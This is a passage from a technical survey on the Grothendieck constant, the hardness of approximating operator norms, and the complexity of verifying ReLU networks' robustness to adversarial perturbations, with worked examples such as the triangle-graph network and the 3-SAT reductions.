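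Noga Alon and Assaf Naor turned this proof into an approximation algorithm in 2004. The new vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the algorithm needs only their inner products, which have simple formulas. It can construct vectors with m + n coordinates that have the same inner products. It then cuts with random hyperplanes and keeps the best signs it finds. The uniform shrinking makes the cuts worse on easy matrices such as the triangle, where it lowers the expected value of a single cut from 4 to about 2.92.

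### The value of K_G

Krivine conjectured that 1.782 was the exact value. Mark Braverman and colleagues disproved this in 2011, but the improvement in their proof was so tiny that they gave no number for it.

Lower bounds on K_G come from matrices whose norms the relaxation badly overestimates. Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie–Reeds' Bound*, describe these matrices as games for two players who cannot communicate. A referee gives Alice a row i and Bob a column j, with probability proportional to |A_ij|. Each answers 1 or −1, and they win if the product of their answers has the same sign as A_ij. If the absolute values of the entries add up to 1, the norm is the largest difference the players can achieve between their chances of winning and losing. The relaxation's value is the largest difference they can achieve if they share an entangled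 quantum state, so K_G measures the greatest advantage entanglement can give in such games. The 2×2 matrix above corresponds to the CHSH game, which players can win 75 percent of the time without entanglement and about 85 percent with it.

A larger ratio requires a game with a penalty for knowing only roughly what the other player received. In one game, Alice and Bob each receive a random vector with many coordinates, and the product of their answers should match the sign of the vectors' inner product. This game's ratio is π/2, about 1.571. Alexander Davie and James Reeds independently found a harder version, in which the referee sometimes gives both players the same vector and requires opposite answers. That raised the lower bound to 1.6769, where it stayed until March 2026. Jones and Malavolta then added another complication of the same kind and raised the bound by 10⁻¹², while a concurrent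 proof by Steven Heilman gave an increase of 10⁻²⁶.

Larger improvements followed within months. In June, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵*, gave the first explicit improvement on Krivine's upper bound, using regions more complicated than the two sides of a hyperplane. In August, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, lowered the upper bound by 10⁻⁴ and raised the lower bound to 6π/11, about 1.714. They worked with an AI research system they had built.

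Their lower bound comes from a limit on all rounding methods of this type. Such a method turns an inner product t into an expected product (2/π)(b_1 t + b_3 t³ + b_5 t⁵ + …). In the worst case, every higher term reduces the result, so the method guarantees a fraction (2/π)(b_1 − |b_3| − |b_5| − …) of the relaxed value. For the plain hyperplane cut this is 0.27, as in the example where 5 fell to 1.4. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026), a companion paper, gives the key inequality b_3 ≥ 2b_1 − 11/6. If b_1 is at most 11/12, the guarantee cannot exceed (2/π)(11/12). If b_1 is larger, b_3 must be positive, and b_1 − b_3 is at most 11/6 − b_1, which is below 11/12. Therefore no method of this type guarantees more than 11/(6π). Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had already shown that such methods can guarantee fractions arbitrarily close to 1/K_G, so K_G is at least 6π/11.

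In October, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) proved the current bounds, 1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799, in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*. They alternated between searching for a matrix on which the rounding methods found so far do poorly and searching for rounding methods that do better on that matrix. Both searches converged on about 1.779. The proved bounds are wider because a lower bound on K_G requires an upper bound on the norm of a huge matrix, which means proving that no choice of signs gives a larger value. This is coNP-hard in general, and they did it only for simpler candidates, using AI tools to check thousands of numerical inequalities.

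The relaxation is more accurate for special matrices. Heilman and colleagues list π/2 as the worst ratio for positive semidefinite matrices. For graph matrices of the form L = MᵀM, the worst ratio is about 1.138, the reciprocal of the Goemans–Williamson constant. The triangle's L nearly reaches it, with a relaxation value of 9 and a true norm of 8, a ratio of 1.125.

### Factors that are NP-hard to achieve

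Johan Håstad proved that approximating Max-Cut to within a factor better than 16/17 is NP-hard. The ∞→1 norm of the incidence matrix M(G) is twice the maximum cut, so approximating this norm to within any factor below 17/16, or 1.0625, is also NP-hard. The ∞→q norm is proportional to the q-th root of the maximum cut, so the corresponding factor is (17/16)^{1/q}, or about 1.03 for q = 2.

The optimal Max-Cut hardness result of 2026 raises the hardness factor from 1.0625 to 1.138. Stronger results need matrices other than incidence matrices, because the Goemans–Williamson algorithm achieves a factor of 1.138 on those.

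Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket proved in 2015 that it is NP-hard to approximate the ∞→1 norm within any factor below π/2. Their proof, which Bhattiprolu and colleagues follow closely, uses a property of random sums. Let s_1, …, s_n be random signs, and let c be a vector of l_2 length 1. If c has a single nonzero entry, the sum c_1 s_1 + … + c_n s_n is always 1 or −1, so its average absolute value is 1. If c consists of many small entries, the sum is close to a Gaussian random variable, and its average absolute value is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

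The reduction starts from Label Cover, an NP-hard problem in which each variable must be given one label from a list, subject to constraints on pairs of variables. The input vector to the constructed matrix has one block for each variable, and a single nonzero entry in a block represents a choice of label. The matrix shrinks inputs whose blocks violate the constraints and outputs the random sums. When a labelling satisfies all the constraints, the output can have its full l_1 length. When every labelling violates many constraints, only spread-out blocks avoid the shrinking, and the output has at most about 0.798 of the full length. An algorithm that estimates the 2→1 norm within a factor below 1/0.798 ≈ 1.253 could distinguish the two cases.

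This also gives the hardness result for the ∞→1 norm, because the ∞→1 norm of BᵀB is the square of the 2→1 norm of Bᵀ, as with L = MᵀM. Squaring the factor 1.253 gives π/2. Since BᵀB is positive semidefinite, the hardness holds even for positive semidefinite matrices, for which the relaxation already achieves the best possible factor.

For general matrices, a gap remained between π/2 and K_G. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer closed it in 2009, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. They showed how to convert any matrix whose ∞→1 norm the relaxation overestimates by a factor r into a proof that approximating the norm within any factor below r is hard. Some matrices have r arbitrarily close to K_G, so approximating the norm within any fixed factor below K_G is hard.

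### The Unique Games proof

A unique game is a list of constraints on variables that each take one of k values. Every constraint involves two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. For example, x − y = 3 modulo 7 fixes x once y is known.

If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find. An algorithm picks a value for one variable, computes its neighbours' values from the constraints, and continues from there. If a contradiction appears, it tries another of the k values. This method fails when even the best assignment violates a few constraints, because one wrong value can make every value deduced from it wrong.

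In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than 1 percent. The full conjecture covers percentages arbitrarily close to 100 and 0, with k depending on how close they are.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One of them, according to *OpenAI Math Collection*, is a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, to unique games. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found that the proof relies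 on an entirely new recursive code rather than on the codes researchers had used before. Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, all in algebraic geometry, because of a misplaced minus sign.

The proof removes the assumption from Raghavendra and Steurer's theorem, so approximating the ∞→1 norm of a general matrix within any fixed factor below K_G is NP-hard in the ordinary sense. Together with the bounds of Heilman and colleagues, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 1.77 unless P = NP, while the semidefinite relaxation guarantees 1.78. The K_G threshold for the norm depends on the conjecture, although OpenAI's hardness proof for Max-Cut does not.

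### Other pairs of norms

How well algorithms can approximate the other norms depends mainly on where p and q lie relative to 2. The table leaves out the pairs for which the norm is easy to compute exactly.

| Input and output norms | Best known factor in polynomial time | Hardness of approximation |
|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 | K_G | NP-hard below K_G |
| ∞→2 and 2→1 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | NP-hard below √(π/2) |
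| other pairs with p ≥ 2 ≥ q | a constant, at most K_G | NP-hard below a constant that depends on p and q |
| p ≥ q, both above 2 or both below 2 | about n^{25/128} | NP-hard for every constant |
| p < q, both above 2 or both below 2 | about n^{25/128} | NP-hard for every constant, under randomised reductions |
| 2→4 | about n^{25/128} | NP-hard only for factors that approach 1 as n grows |

When p ≥ 2 ≥ q, the hardness threshold involves the same Gaussian averages as the π/2 result. Let γ_r be the r-th root of the average of |g|^r, where g is a standard Gaussian variable, so that γ_1 ≈ 0.798 and γ_2 = 1. Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved that approximating the norm within any factor below 1/(γ_{p*}γ_q) is NP-hard, where p* is the dual of p. For p = ∞ and q = 1, this threshold is again π/2. They later found an algorithm whose approximation factor is at most about 1.13 times the threshold,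 which leaves little room for improvement for these pairs.

The approximation guarantee is weaker when p and q are both above 2 or both below it, which includes p = q for every p other than 1, 2 and ∞. Steinberg's algorithm then guarantees only a factor of about n^{25/128}, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix. For n equal to a million, this is about 15, ignoring constants. If p ≥ q as well, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that approximating the norm within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also ruled out factors as large as 2^{(log n)^{1−ε}}, for any fixed ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to a fixed power of log n. Such a factor, called almost polynomial, grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

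For p = q, such results come from amplifying a small gap. The tensor product of A with itself replaces each entry a of A with the block aA. When p ≤ q, the p→q norm of this larger matrix is the square of the original norm. If it is NP-hard to tell whether a norm is at most 1 or at least 1.01, then taking the tensor product of 70 copies of the matrix raises 1.01 to about 2, while a norm of at most 1 stays at most 1. Approximating the norm within a factor of 2 is therefore also NP-hard, and using 700 copies gives the same result for a factor of 1,000. The size of the matrix grows from n to n^70 or n^700, which is still polynomial in n. Letting the number of copies grow with n gives the almost-polynomial factors, but the reduction then takes quasi-polynomial time.

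The ∞→1 norm does not multiply in this way. The 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 2, but its tensor product with itself has norm 8 rather than 4, reached at the input (1, 1, 1, −1). The relaxation's value rises from 2√2 to 8, so the gap between the relaxation and the norm disappears. Amplification must fail for this norm because it would otherwise rule out the constant-factor approximation that Grothendieck's inequality guarantees.

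For p < q, both on the same side of 2, Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved in 2018 that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard under randomised reductions. The random matrix that turns a hard p→2 norm into a p→q norm preserves lengths closely enough to keep a constant gap, and tensor products then enlarge that gap. They also ruled out approximation within almost-polynomial factors unless NP has randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms. If q is an even integer, they can remove the randomness from this last result.

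Much less is known about the 2→4 norm, which matters because of its connection to small-set expansion. The expansion of a set of vertices is the fraction of its edges that leave the set. If a graph's normalised adjacency matrix has 2→4 norm N, measured with averages instead of sums, then a set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has expansion at least 1 − Nδ^{1/4}. With N = 2, at least 80 percent of the edges leave any set made up of one in every 10,000 vertices. The norm must therefore be large if most of a small set's edges stay inside it.

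Boaz Barak and colleagues proved a form of the converse in 2012. An algorithm that could distinguish small 2→4 norms from large ones, relative to the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value, could also decide whether a graph has a small set with few edges leaving it. Raghavendra and Steurer's Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is that this decision is NP-hard, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that the norm is hard to approximate. However, Barak and colleagues found an algorithm that solves this version of the norm problem in time roughly exponential in √n, much less than a search through all sign vectors would take.

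Barak and colleagues' strongest hardness result for the 2→4 norm ruled out approximation within any constant factor, but it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted ETH on 26 October 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it makes no difference in practice. But lower bounds that assume ETH now rest on a false assumption, so the reduction, though still valid, needs a different one to support the same conclusion.

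The Unique Games proof does not fill this gap, because Raghavendra and Steurer showed that their small-set expansion hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but the reverse implication is not known. No heading in the catalogue of OpenAI's October results mentions small-set expansion or the 2→4 norm. It therefore appears to be still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that norm within a constant factor.

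## When is a network's worst-case perturbation exactly an operator norm?

The worst case over a ball is exactly an operator norm for two kinds of network. In a linear network, it is a norm of the weight matrix, which may be easy or hard to compute depending on the property being verified. The second kind has one hidden layer, where pairs of ReLU units compute absolute values and the output adds them up. Verifying even an ordinary class margin in such a network can be as hard as computing the ∞→1 norm. Most trained networks are neither kind, but they usually behave like linear networks close to a given input.

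### Linear networks

A linear network of any depth computes f(x) = Wx + c, because the weight matrices of its layers multiply to a single matrix W. An input perturbation δ changes the output by Wδ.

Suppose the property is that the predicted class stays the same. Let w_c be the row of W for the correct class and w_j the row for a rival. The perturbation changes the margin by (w_c − w_j)·δ, and over the l_p ball of radius ε the margin can fall by at most

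ε||w_c − w_j||_{p*},

where l_{p*} is the dual of l_p. A verifier computes this number once for each rival and compares it with the margin at x_0. The worst perturbation also has a formula for every p, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann derive in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019). On an l_infinity ball, it moves every coordinate by the full ε.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the combined effect of an l_infinity perturbation can be large even if each coordinate contributes little. If a classifier takes 784-pixel images and the weight differences average 0.05 in absolute value, a change of 0.1 per pixel can lower the margin by 3.92, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. The same formula gives the worst-case loss on an example for linear regression with squared error, which is (|y − β·x| + ε||β||_*)², where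 β holds the weights, y is the target and ||·||_* is the dual norm. Adversarial training can then minimize this loss directly, without searching for perturbations, a simplification that *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses throughout.

Checking robustness in this easy case amounts to computing an operator norm. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences w_j − w_c, and suppose every other class scores the same amount b below the correct class c at x_0. The classifier is then robust exactly when ε||D||_{p→∞} is below b, and p→∞ norms are easy to compute for every p.

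Now suppose the outputs are quantities, such as forecasts of electricity demand in m districts, and the property limits the total absolute change in the forecasts, ||Wδ||_1. Over an l_infinity ball of radius ε, the worst case is ε||W||_{∞→1}, which is NP-hard to compute. The network and the ball can be the same as before, so the difficulty comes from the property.

A verifier has to check more combinations of rows for the total change than for class margins. For class margins, it checks the difference between the correct class's row and each other row. For the total change, it checks every sum ±w_1 ± w_2 ± … ± w_m, because the ∞→1 norm is the largest l_1 length of any such sum. With ten outputs there are nine differences and 512 sums, counting a sum and its negative as one. With 1,000 outputs there are 999 differences and 2^999 sums.

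Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines the two properties separately and proves that, for linear networks, checking either one takes polynomial time when inputs and outputs are both measured in l_1 or both in l_infinity. This agrees with the column-sum and row-sum formulas for the 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms. Wurm's definitions use the same norm for inputs and outputs, so they do not cover the NP-hard combination of l_infinity inputs and l_1 outputs.

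### Absolute values from ReLUs

The hardness of the linear case extends to class margins, which are the subject of most robustness questions. A single hidden layer can compute the sum of absolute values inside the network, so the property to verify can be an ordinary margin.

The construction uses the identity

|z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The identity |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) holds because one of the two terms is always zero and the other is |z|. *Convex neural network synthesis for robustness in the 1-norm* (2024) uses this identity to write the l_1 norm of a network's output as a sum of ReLUs, as part of a method for making networks more robust. Wurm also uses a sum of absolute values to turn a limit on the change of many outputs into a limit on one.

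Let A be any matrix with m rows and n columns, and let x_0 be the input to verify. Build a hidden layer with 2m units. For each row a_i of A, one unit computes max(0, a_i·(x − x_0)) and another computes max(0, −a_i·(x − x_0)). The weights are a_i and −a_i, and the biases are −a_i·x_0 and a_i·x_0. The sum of all 2m units is

|a_1·(x − x_0)| + … + |a_m·(x − x_0)| = ||A(x − x_0)||_1.

Let this sum be the score of the rival class, and let the score of the correct class be a positive constant b. The margin is then b − ||A(x − x_0)||_1. It equals b at x_0, and its smallest value on the l_infinity ball of radius ε is b − ε||A||_{∞→1}. The network is therefore robust on that ball exactly when

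ε||A||_{∞→1} < b.

An exact verifier for such networks can compute the norm of any matrix A by binary search, because each run with a new value of b shows whether the norm is below b/ε. If the entries of A are whole numbers, the norm is too, so the search can find it exactly. About 20 runs are enough for a matrix with a million entries of 1 or −1.

For the incidence matrix M(G) of a graph G, the network has one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge. The ∞→1 norm of M(G) is twice the size of the largest cut in G, so with b = 2kε the network is robust exactly when every cut of G contains fewer than k edges. Deciding this is coNP-hard, so exact verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, two classes, first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1, and equal output weights on all hidden units.

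Shrinking the ball does not make the problem easier. Every hidden unit switches on or off at x_0, so the rival's score grows in proportion to the distance from x_0 along each ray from that point. If ε and b both shrink by a factor of 100, the verifier still has to solve the same instance of Max-Cut.

### The triangle network

For the triangle graph, the network has three inputs and six hidden units:

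max(0, x_1 − x_2), max(0, x_2 − x_1),
max(0, x_2 − x_3), max(0, x_3 − x_2),
max(0, x_3 − x_1), max(0, x_1 − x_3).

Let the input be a three-pixel image in which every pixel is 0.5. The units take differences between pixels, so all the biases are zero. The rival's score is |x_1 − x_2| + |x_2 − x_3| + |x_3 − x_1|, which is 0 at the original image.

With ε = 0.1, each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The ∞→1 norm of the triangle's matrix is 4, so the rival's score is at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the network is robust exactly when b exceeds 0.4. The image (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) reaches this maximum, with pixel differences of 0, 0.2 and 0.2. It corresponds to the split that separates the third vertex from the first two.

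If b = 0.5, the worst margin is 0.1 and the network is robust. If b = 0.35, the margin at (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) is −0.05, so this image is an adversarial example. Random testing could easily miss it, because only about 4 percent of the images in the ball change the prediction, and the average margin over the ball is 0.15.

A remark in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* gives this construction for any graph, with inputs between 0 and 1. The input box is an l_infinity ball of radius 1/2. This radius cancels the factor of 2 in the norm, so the network's maximum is exactly the size of the largest cut, which is 2 for the triangle. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, earlier used the same pair of ReLUs for each edge, multiplied by an edge weight that could be positive or negative.

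### Which perturbation balls are hard

The construction also works for other l_p balls. On the l_p ball of radius ε, the largest score of the rival class is ε||A||_{p→1}, so the table of norms shows for which p these networks are hard to verify.

| Perturbation ball | Largest score of the rival | Triangle, ε = 0.1 | Computing it for every A |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | ε times the largest column sum of absolute values | 0.2 | polynomial time |
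| l_2 | ε times the 2→1 norm | about 0.283 | NP-hard |
| l_p with 1 < p < ∞ | ε times the p→1 norm | between 0.2 and 0.4 | NP-hard |
| l_infinity | ε times the ∞→1 norm | 0.4 | NP-hard |

The worst-case perturbation in the l_1 ball is easy to find because the ball has only 2n corners, each of which changes a single coordinate by ε. For a 784-pixel image, that is 1,568 corners to try. In the triangle network, changing one input pixel by 0.1 changes two of the three differences, which gives a score of 0.2.

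The l_2 ball has no corners, and verification over it is hard because of the absolute values. To encode Max-Cut, the network uses the transpose of M(G), with one input per edge and two units per vertex. Each input represents a flow along its edge, and the two units at a vertex together compute the absolute difference between the flow out and the flow in. Choosing whether each vertex has a net flow out or a net flow in splits the vertices into two sets, which defines a cut. By duality, the 2→1 norm of the transpose equals the ∞→2 norm of M(G), which Hendrickx and Olshevsky showed to be 2√maxcut(G). The network is therefore robust on the l_2 ball exactly when b exceeds 2ε√maxcut(G).

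A proof that the network is not robust on an l_2 ball can be short, even though the worst perturbation may involve irrational square roots. The proof lists the sign of the net flow at each vertex. Once those signs are fixed, the rival's score is a linear function, and the dual norm gives its maximum.

The l_1 ball is easy only because these networks have so simple a form. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks of unrestricted depth, verifying a classification on any l_p ball is at least as hard as on an l_infinity ball. The idea is to add layers at the front that reshape the ball. For an l_1 ball, such a layer can multiply each coordinate's deviation from x_0 by n and then clip the result to lie between −ε and ε. Two ReLUs per coordinate are enough, since

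clip(t) = max(0, t + ε) − max(0, t − ε) − ε.

Multiplying by n stretches the l_1 ball until it contains the l_infinity ball of radius ε, and clipping moves every point outside the l_infinity ball onto its surface. The rest of the network therefore receives exactly the points of the l_infinity ball, so verifying the deeper network on the l_1 ball is equivalent to verifying the original network on the l_infinity ball.

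### Networks near a given input

A ReLU network computes a single linear function in any region where no unit switches on or off. The matrix of that function is the Jacobian J, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For a network with L layers of weights,

J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ_1 W_1,

where each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one.

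If the whole ball around x_0 lies in one such region, a perturbation δ changes the output by exactly Jδ, and the results for linear networks apply with J in place of W. Class margins are then easy to verify, but the largest change in the whole output, measured in l_q, is ε||J||_{p→q}, which can still be NP-hard to compute. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a method that divides a network into its linear regions and, for the pairs ∞→1, ∞→2 and 2→1, uses upper and lower bounds on the norm in regions where computing the exact value is infeasible.

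For the triangle network, no ball around x_0 lies in a single region, however small the ball is. The network's units switch where two pixels are equal, and all three pixels are equal at x_0. Each of the six orderings of the pixels has its own region, and all six regions meet at x_0. Where x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ x_3, for example, the rival's score is 2(x_1 − x_3), which is easy to maximise. But the network for a graph on n vertices can have up to n! regions, one for each ordering, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time. Nor can it use the Jacobian at x_0, because the derivative does not exist there. Software that follows the usual convention of setting the derivative of max(0, z) to 0 at z = 0 would return a zero Jacobian, which would wrongly suggest that small changes to the input do not affect the rival's score.

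### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Adversarial training aims to make a network more robust by perturbing each training example to increase the loss as much as possible. A common way to find the perturbation is projected gradient ascent, which starts at a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations, takes a step that increases the loss, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats.

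Roth and colleagues proved that this kind of training is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to ||J||_{p→q} to the ordinary training loss, under certain conditions. The proof requires that the ball lie in one linear region, that the search maximise the l_q distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs, and that p and q each be 1, 2 or ∞. It also takes the limit of very large steps, in which each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient. They call the penalty data-dependent because J varies between training examples.

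In that limit the search becomes a version of the power method, which finds the largest singular value of a matrix by multiplying a vector repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose. For the ∞→1 norm, it starts with an input vector v and repeats two steps:

u = sign(Jv), then v = sign(Jᵀu).

The method first chooses the best output signs for the current input, then the best input signs for those output signs. For other norms, it also raises the absolute values to a power and rescales the result. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the program never writes out J.

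*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already applied such a method to Jacobians to find a single perturbation that disturbs a network on many images. It maximises the sum of ||J(x)δ||_q^q over a set of images x, where J(x) is the Jacobian of one hidden layer. Stacking these Jacobians into one tall matrix reduces the problem to computing a single p→q norm.

To test the theory, Roth and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The adversarial perturbations they found were closely aligned with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian. Penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value made a network as resistant to ten-step attacks as adversarial training did. Penalising the singular values of each layer's weights, which does not take the data into account, helped very little. For both the adversarially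 trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty, the linear approximation remained accurate up to the perturbation size used in training, a larger range than the theorem covers.

These experiments support the link between attacks and norms, but they measured robustness by attacking the networks, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The largest singular value is also the 2→2 norm, which the power method computes reliably. For the hard norms, the theorem equates adversarial training with penalizing the value the iteration finds, which can be much smaller than the true norm.

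### Why the iteration gives no certificate

Every vector v that the iteration produces lies in the unit ball, so ||Jv||_q is at most ||J||_{p→q}. The iteration therefore gives a lower bound on the norm and a perturbation that achieves it. To certify robustness, a verifier needs an upper bound, which must hold for every vector in the ball.

The bound can be poor even for a 2×2 matrix. Let J have the rows (10, −9) and (−9, 10), and start the ∞→1 iteration at v = (1, 1). Then Jv = (1, 1), so u = (1, 1), and the next v is again (1, 1). The iteration stops with the value 2. The norm is 38, reached at (1, −1), which J maps to (19, −19). If a network had this Jacobian throughout the ball and the property allowed a total output change of 10ε, the iteration would find a change of only 2ε and miss the violation at 38ε.

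Restarting from random points usually fixes this example, since only about one direction in 30 leads to the lower value. With many inputs, however, the iteration can stop at many more points, and its output doesn't show whether a better vector exists. Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020) show in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* that for p and q strictly between 1 and ∞, the iteration's fixed points are the critical points of the ratio ||Ax||_q/||x||_p, which need not be global maxima. They note that for general matrices the iteration is not guaranteed to reach the maximum.

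For non-negative matrices with p ≥ q, the iteration finds the norm from any positive starting vector, under mild conditions on where the zeros are. Gautier and colleagues extended this guarantee to some positive matrices with p < q. For positive matrices, each step can also provide an upper bound. In the 2→2 case, Objois and Vladu give the formula

||A||²_{2→2} = the minimum over all positive x of the largest ratio (AᵀAx)_i / x_i,

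so any positive x gives an upper bound. For the matrix with rows (10, 9) and (9, 10), the vector (1, 2) shows that the norm lies between 18.0 and 23.3. The true value is 19.

The formula can give a false certificate when the matrix has negative entries. For the matrix with rows (10, −9) and (−9, 10), whose 2→2 norm is also 19, the vector (1, 1) gives a supposed upper bound of 1. This matrix is easy to fix, because reversing the signs of its second row and second column makes every entry positive, but the Jacobian of a trained network usually has a mixture of signs that reversing rows and columns cannot remove.

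## Is verifying a general ReLU network harder than computing a norm?

Verifying a general ReLU network exactly is no harder than computing an ∞→1 norm exactly, because each problem translates into the other in polynomial time. But the network problem is harder to approximate. A polynomial-time algorithm estimates the ∞→1 norm to within a factor of 1.78, while unless P = NP, no such algorithm approximates the maximum of a one-hidden-layer network within any factor at all. Maximizing these networks is also hard over the l_1 ball, where norms are easy to compute.

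### From logical formulas to networks

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The problem is to find values that make every clause true. Guy Katz and colleagues reduced this problem to network verification in an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name.

Their network represents true by 1 and false by 0, so "not x" has the value 1 − x. If a clause's literals have values q_1, q_2 and q_3, then

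1 − max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3)

is 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 when none is. The ReLU keeps the result at exactly 1 even if two or three literals are true. Summing over all m clauses gives m exactly when the values satisfy the formula.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, whereas a verifier's inputs range over a continuous set. If every input is 1/2, so is every literal, the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true, even in an unsatisfiable formula. Katz and colleagues therefore attached a gadget, meaning a small subnetwork, to each input. It computes

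max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, and the property to check requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that it excludes nothing. At x = 2ε, for example, the result is 0, and for every x between 0 and 1 it falls in the permitted range. Their replacement is

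max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fitted the whole reduction into one hidden layer. For a formula with n variables, the network computes

f(x) = Σ_i |x_i − 1/2| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3),

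where the second sum runs over the clauses C. On the cube of inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only at the corners. At a corner, the second sum counts the false clauses. So f reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, f is at most n/2 − 1. Rounding x to the nearest corner leaves some clause false. Let r be the total distance that rounding moves this clause's three inputs. Those inputs lower the first sum by r, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − r, so f is at least 1 below n/2.

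This gap makes the problem easy to state as one of robustness. Let f be the rival's score, let the correct class have the constant score n/2 − 1/2, and let the original input have every coordinate equal to 1/2. The cube is then the l_infinity ball of radius 1/2 around that input. The worst-case margin is −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it is not.

Shorter clauses work the same way. For example, setting both a and b to true satisfies the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", and f(1, 1) = 1. Adding "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The four clause terms then add up to |a − b| + |a + b − 1|, and f never exceeds 0.

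Sälzer and Lange also showed that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, so the hardness does not depend on special weights such as 1/2. The inputs −d/c² and 1/c then replace 0 and 1.

The Max-Cut network built from absolute values has only one hidden layer, yet verifying it exactly is hard. Its rival score is convex because all its output weights are positive. The clause terms in f have negative weights, which aren't needed for exact hardness but make approximation much harder for networks than for norms.

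### Counterexamples are short

Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample is in NP because one can check it by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap here too. An input is a list of real numbers, and the argument did not limit how many digits those numbers might need.

They closed the gap with a different short proof, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and finding an input in the ball that matches the list and has a margin of zero or less is a linear program, a problem of satisfying linear inequalities that algorithms solve in polynomial time. (For an l_2 ball it is a convex quadratic program, which is also easy.) If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits. So if a counterexample exists, a short one does too, and the original argument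 also works.

Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-complete, and proving robustness is coNP-complete. Wurm proves membership in these classes using Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem about statements built from addition, comparison and quantifiers over the real numbers. The theorem puts "some input in the ball has a margin of zero or less" in NP because its only quantifier is "some". Statements with alternating quantifiers fall at higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. For example, a network has a backdoor if *some* trigger misleads it on *every* input. Wurm proves that detecting a backdoor is complete for the level above NP when the trigger's values come from a finite list, so a polynomial number of robustness checks could not determine whether one exists unless levels of the hierarchy coincide.

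Computing the ∞→1 norm is at the same level of complexity as verifying robustness. A sign vector x with ||Ax||_1 ≥ t is a short proof that the norm is at least t, but nobody knows of short proofs in general that it is below t. Deciding whether the norm is at least t is NP-complete, since the problem is in NP and Max-Cut reduces to it.

The previous section translated matrices into networks, and a translation in the other direction must also exist because both problems are NP-complete. A fast exact method for computing the ∞→1 norm would therefore give a fast exact verifier for every ReLU network, however deep. The translation from networks to matrices has little practical use, because it goes through a logical formula and a graph and can produce a far larger matrix. It also preserves only the yes/no answer, so a good estimate of the matrix's norm may be no help in estimating the network's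 margin.

### Proofs of robustness can be long

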